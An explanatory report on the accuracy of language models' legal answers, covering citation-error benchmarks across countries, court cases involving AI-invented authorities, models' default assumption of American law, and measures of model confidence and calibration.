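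The obvious objection is the time required, since Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a test with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. They also want the test to keep a copy of each source as it stood on the relevant date, and for Saint Alder, someone would first have to obtain the current act. Their own trial used only 18 answers, which they wrote by hand to contain particular faults. It shows that reviewers can label the faults separately, but it doesn't measure how often models commit them. They accept that the approach would matter less if it rarely changed the verdict on a system, though evidence from Colombia suggests that it would change the verdict a great deal.

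### What 15 models got wrong about Colombian law

For their October 2026 study, Manrique and colleagues collected 1,042 questions across ten areas of law, from constitutional law to tax. Law students and the project's legal staff wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed and often edited them. The set had 305 multiple-choice questions, 682 short-answer questions and 55 longer case problems. They tested 15 models, from Command R (August 2024) to recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None could search the web or read a supplied document.

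On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, 0.905, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.869 and GPT-5.4 at 0.859. Command R came last at 0.577, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A few questions were unfair to every model. Some asked about an attached resolution that the prompt did not include, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

When the models had to write their own answers, none scored above 0.451 for correctness. Two language models, GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1, each compared every answer with an expert's reference answer and gave it a mark between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of their marks. GLM 5.2 was also one of the 15 models tested, so it marked its own answers too. Three quarters of each mark depended on whether the answer and the reference contained the same factual statements, and the rest on general similarity of meaning.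 A correct answer could lose marks by leaving out one of the expert's points or adding another, so a score of 0.451 does not mean that 45% of the best model's answers were right.

A human check suggests that the automatic marking was too harsh. A legal expert and two students reviewed 323 answers that a separate judge model had graded, without seeing its grades or knowing which model had written each answer. They considered 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the judge model accepted only 8.8%. Even the reviewers found most answers unsuitable for a lawyer's use, although their figure averages strong models with weak ones.

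The models did worst on exact facts. Seven of the ten lowest-scoring questions asked which judge had written a ruling or which article contained a rule. Four of these concerned Law 2220 of 2022, Colombia's statute on conciliation, a way of settling disputes with a neutral third party. One asked which article sets out who can be a conciliator (article 28), and the average mark was 0.09. Some of the rulings were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, but the 2022 statute should not have been too recent for most of the models.

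The designers had rated questions about whether a rule exists or which judge decided a case as low in complexity, but the average marks on these were 0.28 and 0.24, compared with 0.51 for explaining the difference between two legal concepts. A person who can explain the concepts can normally look up the article too, so users may assume that a model that explains the law well also cites it correctly.

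Relevance is also a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. All 15 models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 for relevance, but the correlation between relevance and correctness across all 11,055 written answers was only 0.08.

Manrique and colleagues also examined the citations in answers to 350 of the questions, using GPT-5.4 to judge each citation of a numbered norm, such as an article or a statute. Of 5,140 citations, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were to a real norm that did not support the claim, and 1.6% were to a norm that does not exist. GPT-5.4's own citations were correct 90.3% of the time, compared with 23.1% for Nemotron 49B, an open model from Nvidia. Invented norms were most common in weak models, reaching 5.8% for Amazon's Nova Lite.

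In 91% of the cases it checked, the legal team agreed with the judge about whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. All the disagreements were faults that the judge had missed, so the true share of correct citations is probably somewhat below 53.2%. GPT-5.4's 90.3% needs particular caution because the model graded its own answers. If it wrongly believes an article contains a rule, it may make the same mistake when it grades the citation. Manrique and colleagues did find that, compared with the human marks, GPT-5.4 marked its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, but those marks were for overall quality rather than citations.

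The instructions may also have increased the number of false citations. They described the model as an expert in Colombian law and required it to cite a norm, and the short-answer form had a field for one. This strongly encouraged guessing when a model could state the rule but not the article.

### Why checking that a citation exists is not enough

A program that looked up all 5,140 Colombian citations and deleted the non-existent ones would remove about 80 and leave more than 2,300 that were real but wrong. The share of correct citations would rise from 53.2% to 54.1%. The human check did not separately test the judge's distinction between wrong and invented norms, but even if five times as many were invented, the program would still miss most of the errors. In the three-city study, Curran and colleagues also found that wholly non-existent laws were rare, at 0.5%.

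This is partly because legislatures number sections in sequence, so a wrong guess usually matches a real section. Saint Alder's act has sections 1 to 60, and 59 of them are wrong for the tenant's question. But a made-up pair of party names with a made-up year will usually match no real judgment.

Results from Japan fit this explanation. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave 21 essay questions to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, in versions from February 2024 to April 2025. Each model answered every question under three sets of instructions, which produced 189 essays. A law graduate checked every law and precedent the essays mentioned. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinations, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%).

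The Japanese figure for laws looks much better than the Colombian one, but the tests differ. In the Japanese test, the graduate counted a mention as false if its name or number matched no real source, or if the words it quoted contradicted the original. If an essay correctly named a real article but cited it for the wrong rule, the mention would apparently pass that test but count as an error in the Colombian one.

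In the Japanese results, o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions, though it also cited far more sources than the other models. Law professors still scored its essays higher than GPT-4o's, giving them about 30 marks out of 100 compared with about 17. A model that attempts a fuller legal argument can also produce more false law. Supplying the relevant articles reduced o3's rate of false mentions from 30.8% to 22.8%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 17.6% to 5.1%.

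Models struggle to recall judgments even in the best-documented legal system. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) tested 21 models without search on questions drawn from 1,000 American judgments. In one task, models read a legal problem based on a judgment and had to name the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. The scoring was severe, because a relevant case counted against the model if the court had not cited it.

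Even when their responses scored low, the models usually named a specific case or citation, though the instructions had told them to list cases directly. For 20 of the 21 models, over 94% of low-scoring responses named one, and for GPT-5-mini the figure was 89%. Some of those cases may have been real and relevant, so these figures aren't rates of fabrication.

In another task, models had to name the case behind an anonymised set of facts. Naming a wrong case still earned two points out of five, or 40 out of 100. Eighteen of the models scored between 34 and 44, about what a model would get by naming a wrong case every time.

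Chen and colleagues then told three smaller models not to guess when unsure of a citation. The share of failed responses that named an authority fell from 100% to 62.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but barely changed for Mistral 7B, at 98.3%. None of the three models became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

Finding misattributions takes more than a list of real cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find errors they had planted in legal briefs. It caught every non-existent citation and 84% of the misrepresented judgments, but only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Anyone checking Saint Alder law would face the same obstacle with any act or amendment that is not online.

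### What good marks can hide

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 250 questions from a Bangladeshi Facebook group where lawyers give advice. The models were asked to answer in Bengali, in five sentences or fewer, and to cite the relevant law. Bangladeshi lawyers graded the answers to 50 of the questions. Average marks ranged from 3.38 out of 5 for Llama 3 70B to 4.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

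Those marks combine accuracy with completeness, conciseness and clarity, so an answer with 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would still average 4.25. GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 4.37 for accuracy alone, but that doesn't show how many of its citations were right. Aftahee and colleagues report, without giving counts, that the models produced fabricated case citations, wrong procedures and potentially harmful advice. Their study is evidence that these errors occur in answers to Bangladeshis' real questions, but it cannot show whether they are more common in Bangladesh than in Colombia.

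### False law in court

Some of this material has reached judges. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations listed 2,203 in October 2026, up from 912 in late January. The October total included 1,264 matters from that year. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

Most of the recorded cases are American. Of 50 consecutive entries from 9 to 23 January 2026, 44 came from the United States, three from Israel, and one each from Australia, Chile and the United Kingdom. Nearly all concerned judgments, and only one involved a misrepresented statute or other legal rule.

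In the Israeli and Chilean entries, courts penalized litigants or their lawyers for citing a single invented judgment. A small claims court in Rehovot ordered a litigant without a lawyer to pay 3,000 shekels. A court in Nazareth refused to award legal costs to the winning side because its lawyer had cited a judgment that did not exist, and a court in Concepción, Chile, fined a lawyer for the same thing. Both countries have millions of people, so they are small only compared with the United States.

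Decision-makers in South Africa were also relying on false authorities in 2026. *South Africa* (Broughton, 2026) describes an acting judge's ruling on where two separated parents should send their children to school. The father's lawyers found at least 11 fictitious or inaccurate citations in the ruling, and a senior law librarian confirmed the errors. One citation was to a non-existent case, *Lubbe v Volkswagen SA*. Others paired a real case with the wrong citation or quotation.

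The appeal judge who examined the citations said that AI was the most plausible explanation for *Lubbe*, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it. She referred the matter to the body that disciplines lawyers. The appeal failed because the court considered the original decision correct despite its citations.

In a second case, the false authority supported a false rule. A commissioner at the national labour dispute body had to decide whether six dismissed Post Office workers could pursue their claims while the company was in business rescue, which protects firms in financial trouble. The commissioner ruled that they could, relying on a judgment that does not exist. Broughton reported in October that the citation number belonged to a real judgment about immigration and spousal visas. The Labour Court inferred that the commissioner had relied on AI, held that the law barred the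 claims during business rescue, and stopped the arbitration.

That citation would have passed a careless check, because a search for its number alone would have found a genuine judgment. The workers, who had not made the mistake, must now wait until the business rescue ends.

In a third South African dispute, the judge left open whether the disputed citations came from AI. Moyo (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* that the Labour Court halted a disciplinary hearing against three municipal employees in July. The employees argued that all but one of the authorities cited in a ruling by the hearing's chairperson either did not exist or did not support the ruling. The court could not verify several of them, and the chairperson had not explained the citations.

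### Why the tracker cannot give rates by country

The tracker doesn't show that models state American law less accurately than Chilean law. A false citation is recorded only if someone uses it in a legal dispute, another person checks it, a judge mentions it in a decision, and the tracker's compiler finds that decision, and each of these steps is more likely in some countries than in others.

Suppose that people in one country file 1,000 documents with AI help, 10% of them contain false law, and half of those lead to a published finding. The tracker gains 50 entries. In a smaller country, people file 100 such documents and 40% contain false law, but only one in twenty of those leads to a published finding. The tracker gains two entries, although the rate of false law is four times as high.

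The false citations in the South African schooling case came to light because lawyers checked them, a librarian could confirm whether they were real, and the court published its criticism. Where many judgments are missing from public databases, as in the Pacific, even a careful opponent may be unable to tell whether a case is fictitious or just unavailable. A lack of entries from a small state is therefore weak evidence that people there are getting accurate answers from models.

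The tracker also over-represents errors that are easy to notice. A judge who cannot find a case knows at once that something is wrong, but someone has to read a misattributed authority to discover the error. This may be one reason misattribution appears in 42% of the recorded matters but accounts for nearly all the faulty citations in the Colombian test. Another possible reason is that most court filings in the tracker cite judgments, which models invent more readily than statutes.

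Most everyday legal questions never reach a court. If the Saint Alder tenant cites the wrong section in a letter to the landlord and then gives up, no court will record the error.

### Have newer models fixed this?

More people are using models, so the growing number of court matters does not show that the models are getting worse. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same 92 drafting tasks to eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations to American cases and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

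The rate of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Part of the increase may come from attempting harder citations, since newer models cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5 and chose less famous ones. At 6.57%, a reader checking a document with 20 citations still has to catch 1.3 false ones on average, plus any misrepresented cases.

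GPT-5.4, a later model, did better in Colombia, where 90.3% of its citations were correct under a definition that also counted misattribution as an error. But the Colombian test covered numbered norms, while the American one covered only judgments. The two studies therefore don't show whether GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.1 or simply had an easier kind of authority to recall.

Both studies predate the GPT-6 models, but Demir tested one of the smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna, along with other inexpensive models including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model had to pick, from several holdings (legal rulings), the one an American court had cited a case for. When Demir removed the correct holding, the six general-purpose language models still chose a wrong one 38–86% of the time, even though they could answer "none of these".

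The strongest models probably cite the statutes of a country like Colombia much more reliably than their predecessors did. The models that free services provide may not have improved as much, and there is little reason to expect 90% accuracy for Saint Alder, because far fewer lawyers write about its statutes than about Colombia's.

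## Which country's law does a model assume when none is named?

People often ask legal questions without saying where they live. The answer to "How long can my landlord keep my deposit?" depends on the jurisdiction, so a model has to settle on one before it can state a rule. A model's *jurisdictional default* is the country whose law it assumes when the user names none. Even a model that had learned every section of Saint Alder's tenancy act could give a tenant there English law if its default were England.

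Some questions don't need this step. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of what models know, sorts questions by whether people in several regions could plausibly ask the same thing but need different answers because local rules differ. Questions about legal ages, tax thresholds and time limits for going to court fit that description, but a question about what a lease is mostly doesn't.

### Clues in the question

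When the user names no country, a model has only the clues in their wording. "Universal Credit" points to the United Kingdom and a W-2 form to the United States. A dollar sign is a weaker clue, since Canada, Australia and several Caribbean states also use dollars. The language of the question is always available, but many countries may share it. These clues make some countries' rules more likely to appear in the text the model predicts, normally without a separate step in which it checks them.

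People in a small country are especially likely to be given the wrong country's law when a larger neighbour speaks the same language. AK Niederösterreich's *Im ersten Halbjahr 2026* (2026), a press release from the chamber that advises workers in Lower Austria, lists false legal advice from AI as a particular challenge. According to The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026), the chamber's advisers often see chatbots mix up German and Austrian employment law. Both countries call a dismissal a *Kündigung*, but an employee generally has two weeks to challenge one in Austria and three in Germany. Germany also generally requires a dismissal to be in writing, while Austria usually accepts a spoken one. An Austrian employee who relied on German law might think a spoken dismissal was invalid and miss the two-week deadline.

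These are advisers' reports, so they don't show how common the error is. There are similar reports about questions asked in English. The Open University asked chatbots the kind of questions its free law clinic receives, and the first answers often used American law without saying so. For some of the questions, even specifying the UK would have been too vague, because England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland have different rules on renting a home.

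### An audit in English and Chinese

Wang and Suresh (2026) measured this default in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance, minimum wages and tax filing, in both English and Mandarin Chinese, without naming a country or its institutions. They tested four models from the United States (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from China (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B). Each model answered both versions of every prompt with no added instructions, when told to be direct and concise, and when told to give only one answer, for a total of 2,520 answers.

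A bilingual annotator labelled each answer with the country whose framework it mainly used, without seeing which model had written it. An answer that mentioned the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American even if it never named the United States. Other labels covered comparisons of several countries, answers that gave only general principles, and refusals. A second person relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

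The table shows averages across the seven models.

| Language and instructions | US | China | Another country | Several countries | General principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, none added | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Chinese, none added | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| English, only one answer | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, only one answer | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

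Without added instructions, the models did not choose a country in 72% of their English answers. Telling them to be concise changed little, but telling them to give only one answer roughly tripled the share that used American law. A business that adds a one-answer instruction to its chatbot may therefore make it default to American law, even though the underlying model usually doesn't choose a country.

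The language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. When limited to one answer in English, the Chinese companies' models used American law 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American companies' models. Wang and Suresh suggest that English legal terms appear mostly alongside American institutions in training text, and that human feedback during later training may reinforce the models' use of American law, but they did not test either explanation.

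The Chinese prompts may also have hinted at mainland China. They are in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not, and one includes *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of an appeal procedure in mainland law. Some of the 51% may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of the wording. The prompts were also noun phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", which invite a general overview more than a tenant's question does, so people with a real dispute may get single-country answers more often than the first row suggests.

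### American answers in other languages

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested more languages with more concrete questions. They translated 44 questions, about topics such as the legal drinking age and the number of paid vacation days, into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 *locales*, meaning a country paired with one of its languages. They put the questions to 32 models without naming a country. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched each reply to the countries whose answers it gave. People checked a sample of 80 of these judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

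For questions in languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of the replies, though it would be correct by coincidence for the relevant locales 26% of the time. Mor-Lan and colleagues divide these replies into five types, the last of which is a control, not an error.

| Type | What the model does | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, gives the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
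| Intrusion | Adds the American answer to a correct local one | Asked in Korean for a telephone country code, lists Korea's, America's and Japan's | 17.5% |
| Selection | Chooses the answer that matches America's where the language has several | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, gives 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain | 8.7% |
| Framing | Uses the US or English as a point of comparison | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, compares Spanish with English | 1.4% |
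| Valid overlap | Gives a local answer that happens to match America's | Asked in Indonesian for the drinking age, gives 21 | Not an error |

The most common type is also one of the mildest, because a Korean user who reads three labelled country codes can pick the right one. The French user who gets an American date has no local answer. A single score for American bias doesn't show this difference.

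Law appears to be the least affected of the five subject areas, with American answers only 5 percentage points more common than chance would produce. Much of this is because two of the three questions in that group, on jaywalking fines and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers, so countries often agree by chance. The drinking age, parental leave and the minimum driving age are legal rules too, but they are in the group about the state and country, where the excess was 30 points.

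Models also favour some countries over others with the same language. Mor-Lan and colleagues scored each locale by dividing its share of the models' answers by the share it would have if models treated all locales evenly. A score above 1 means a country appears too often. Spain, Mexico and Argentina scored high in Spanish, while Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador scored low. In English, the United States scored high, and South Africa, New Zealand and Australia scored low.

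Scores tended to rise by about 0.19 for every tenfold increase in the number of people who speak the language in a country. The number of speakers accounts for only 41% of the variation, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo scored low despite having tens of millions of French speakers. The researchers aimed to include only countries with at least a million native speakers of a language, so the test included nowhere as small as Saint Alder. If the trend held down to 90,000 people, Saint Alder would score about a third of a point below New Zealand, which is already under-represented.

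Post-training increased the models' bias towards the United States but reduced the imbalance between neighbouring countries. It led models to list answers for more countries in each reply. They therefore included smaller places more often, but the country they tended to add was the United States.

### When does an American answer count as biased?

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) does not penalise a model for mentioning American law if the model openly says which law it is using. The test uses 3,077 English-language questions that people had put to chatbots about subjects such as health, money and law. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, scores the replies.

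The judge first checks the question for clues to the jurisdiction. A US state or an American programme such as Medicare establishes an American context, while the NHS or a non-dollar currency establishes a different one. If the question contains no such clue, the jurisdiction counts as unknown. The judge then looks for signs that the reply defaults to an American context, such as presenting an American regulator as the main authority, dollar amounts as universal, or at-will employment (the American rule that an employer can usually dismiss someone without a reason) as general law.

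A reply with any of these signs fails unless it says explicitly and prominently that the information is American, or prompts the user to check local rules. If the question establishes another country, the reply passes if it applies that country's framework correctly.

Without web search, GPT-5.4 failed on 3–5% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10–11% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 13–14%. With search, Claude's failure rate rose to about 21%. Only 247 of the questions were about law, and many of the others didn't depend on jurisdiction, so the rates for legal questions alone could be much higher.

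The exception is generous, because a reply can state an American deadline, add "check your local rules" and pass. The test also detects only American defaults, so a model would pass if it applied English law to the Saint Alder tenant's question, or German law to an Austrian's, without saying so. People also found the criterion hard to apply. Agreement between two annotators was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose only to 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements.

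### Does naming the country solve the problem?

Naming the country helps, but answers can still include some foreign law. When Mor-Lan and colleagues added the country to each question, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors involved the American answer. The Local also warns that mentioning Austria doesn't guarantee an answer based entirely on Austrian law.

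*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish the laws of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase. The test has 6,149 questions on 55 such issues, all reviewed by legal professionals.

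When a multiple-choice question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 98.3%. Both did about as well when each option gave a conclusion for each of the three jurisdictions. In the hardest task, the models had to pick each jurisdiction's conclusion from a pool. Claude matched all three correctly in 86.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 in 43.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40.5%.

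Yang and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to connect rules with the right country. That fits Claude's results better than GPT-5.6's. GPT-5.6 matched each place correctly only 47–51% of the time, barely more often than it matched all three, so when it got one place wrong, it usually seems to have got all three wrong. A model that confused California with Germany would normally still get China right. The answer format or the scoring may therefore explain part of the drop.

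The near-perfect scores also warrant caution, because the researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all agreed on its answer and authorities, which removed many of the questions that models find difficult. All three jurisdictions are also large and well documented, so the results are little evidence of whether a model would distinguish Saint Alder's law from England's.

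### Ask, assume or give a range?

Suppose someone who works in Vienna asks in English, "My employer dismissed me on Monday without giving a reason. How long do I have to challenge it?" The answer is generally two weeks. The only clues to the country are the language and perhaps the word "dismissed", since an American might have written "fired". A model that assumes American law could reply that employers usually need no reason, and that a discrimination complaint has a deadline of 180 or 300 days. Both statements are broadly right for the United States, but the writer could miss the Austrian deadline by relying on them.

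The model could instead ask where the person works. This adds another message, and anyone who leaves without replying learns nothing. The question also has to be specific enough. The country is usually enough for an Australian dismissal, but for an Australian tenancy the model needs the state, and a newcomer may not know which level of government makes the rule. Wang and Suresh point out that frequent questions can burden the newcomers and multilingual users they are meant to help.

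Stating which country's law it assumes and then answering lets the model help users in that country faster. Everyone else has to notice the assumption, realise that it matters and write back. Giving the range of answers across likely countries avoids the extra message, but it makes the reply longer and requires the model to keep several countries' rules apart. It also helps only people whose country is included.

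Suppose 100 people send the Vienna question, 60 of them from the United States, 35 from Britain, Canada and Australia, and five from smaller places. If the model asks which country they mean, all 100 have to send a short reply. If it assumes American law, it gives 40 people the wrong rule, and if a quarter of them overlook the stated assumption, ten may act on it. If it gives a range covering the four large countries, it leaves out only five people, but they will nearly always be from small jurisdictions.

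Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask for the location when it is missing or, if it answers anyway, state the assumed country at the start. They did not test whether users notice such statements. For deadlines, asking seems the better choice, because a user who overlooks the assumption can lose their claim, while answering a question takes a few seconds. The model can warn in the same reply that some countries allow only two weeks. When the question contains a strong clue to the country, such as a mention of Universal Credit, it is more sensible to state the assumption and answer.

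Asking also helps the Saint Alder tenant, because the model has no reason to consider whether it knows the island's law until the tenant names the island.

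## Can a model tell when it does not know the law?

Once the tenant has named Saint Alder, and before citing a section number, a careful model would recognize how little of the island's law it has learned. Models have some signals to go on, since word probabilities, stated confidence and the consistency of their answers all tend to be higher when the answer is right. These signals are weakest for errors that a model has learned as firmly as facts, such as Saint Alder's old 30-day limit.

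### How to score a confidence signal

A confidence signal can be useful because its numbers match how often the answers are right (calibration) or because it ranks right answers above wrong ones (*discrimination*).

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right:

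ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, n is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose a model answers 20 questions about Saint Alder's tenancy act. It gives ten answers at 90% confidence, of which six are right, and ten at 30% confidence, of which two are right. The ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.20, so its confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result can change with the choice of bins.

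The standard measure of discrimination is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

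A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Of the 20 answers above, 8 are right and 12 are wrong, which makes 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 pairs and the same confidence in 40. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (48 + 20) / 96, or 0.71.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives 30% confidence to every section number and gets 30% of them right, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5, so the tenant can't tell which section numbers to trust. If it gives 99% to every right number and 95% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but it still sounds sure of the wrong ones. Software could hide all answers below 97%, but finding that cutoff requires a set of questions with known answers, which may not exist for Saint Alder.

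### Token probabilities

Software can multiply or average the probabilities a model gives the tokens in its answer. If a model gives "34" a probability of 85% after the word "section", it has probably seen that number in this context. If it splits the probability among 12, 27 and 34, it is guessing.

But these figures only measure how likely the wording is. A model that could equally well write "21 days" or "three weeks" splits its probability between two correct answers. A superseded number can also get a high probability if many old pages repeat it. Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

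A method called *P(True)* avoids the problem of wording. The software shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and compares the raw scores, or logits, for the tokens "True" and "False":

P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of True − logit of False))

If the logit for "True" is 2 higher than the logit for "False", P(True) is 88%. Terven and colleagues rescaled this score using 500 trivia questions with known answers, then used it to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release. On new questions from the same collection, 23% of the released answers were wrong. On a different collection, the filter did worse than never answering, under a scoring rule that penalised errors. A filter tuned on Californian law could fail in the same way on Saint Alder's.

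### Confidence stated in numbers or words

When a model is asked how sure it is, it generates a number the same way it generates the answer, and nothing forces that number to match its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that got 16–29% of a set of hard ten-option questions right. Their stated confidence was 60–78 points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above their token probabilities for the same answers, so the token probabilities indicated doubt that the stated confidence did not reflect.

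*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* found the same overconfidence about statutes in its small test of Saudi and European data protection law. The three models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 for wrong citations and 0.95 for correct responses. Of the 90 wrong citations, 82 concerned the Saudi law. No confidence cutoff could have removed most of the wrong citations without also removing most of the correct responses.

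That test also included trap questions, which asked for an article that does not exist. The instructions let the models reply that there was none or that they were unsure, and they did so on 89% of the European traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones. One Saudi trap asked which article of the law sets a 72-hour deadline, which is in the implementing regulations instead. A model has to know a statute fairly well to recognise that a rule is not in it.

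Consumer chatbots differ considerably in how often they are confidently wrong about legal cases. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked three of them to decide cases and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. These shares depend on accuracy as well as confidence, so they don't measure calibration alone.

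Some recent models can state sensible probabilities that their answers are right. ConfidenceBench tested 15 models on 200 English multiple-choice questions and scored them with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser. On questions that nobody could answer from memory, such as the colour of a Madrid kiosk on a particular day, models tended to state 25%, as they should when guessing.

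Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse on local facts. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions about local history, customs and language, written by native speakers in 11 languages and without answer options. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, but its ECE was 39 points. When most models stated more than 90% confidence, they were right only 20–50% of the time. The tenant's question is closer to these questions than to the Madrid kiosk example, because it is local and open-ended and looks like something a model might know.

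*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. If this pattern holds for legal questions, models will tend to be most overconfident about small jurisdictions, where the questions are hardest for them.

Wording such as "certainly" or "I think" isn't a much better signal. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers to exam questions were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 models didn't differ significantly with wording.

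### Asking the same question again

A model that guesses a section number may guess a different one next time. In their three-city comparison, Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times. They counted how often the most common reply appeared and compared that count with the share of replies that contained an error. Errors tended to be less frequent when more of the replies agreed. The rank correlation was −0.89 for all errors and −0.94 for major errors, where −1 would mean that every increase in agreement came with fewer errors.

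This result is encouraging, but it overstates how much agreement reveals about a single answer. The correlation appears to compare ten groups of answers, one for each level of agreement, and averaging within groups removes most of the noise. The correlation for GPT-4o alone was −0.60. Two replies also counted as the same only if they matched word for word, so a model that rephrased a correct answer looked inconsistent.

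*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured the link between agreement and correctness question by question and found it much weaker. Participants drew 50 replies per question from three GPT-4.1 models, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of the science runs, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and in 48% of those runs that answer was wrong. Some of this agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list of options, which would not arise with an open question from a tenant.

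A model can only be consistently wrong if its errors fall mostly on one answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no single wrong answer accounts for more than a third of a model's wrong replies, then with enough samples, any answer that makes up more than a third of all replies must be right. But the models in that study concentrated their errors so heavily that an answer typically had to make up 67–75% of replies before it was safe to accept, and no one can calculate this threshold without knowing the right answers.

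### Asking different models

In the Colombian test, checking one model's answer against another's would often have missed errors because the models tended to make the same ones. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random among the three wrong options. Manrique and colleagues also scored the most common answer among all 15 models. It got 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

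The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above their average, so someone who doesn't know which model is best for Colombian law would probably gain from using it. But choosing stronger models doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards and found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

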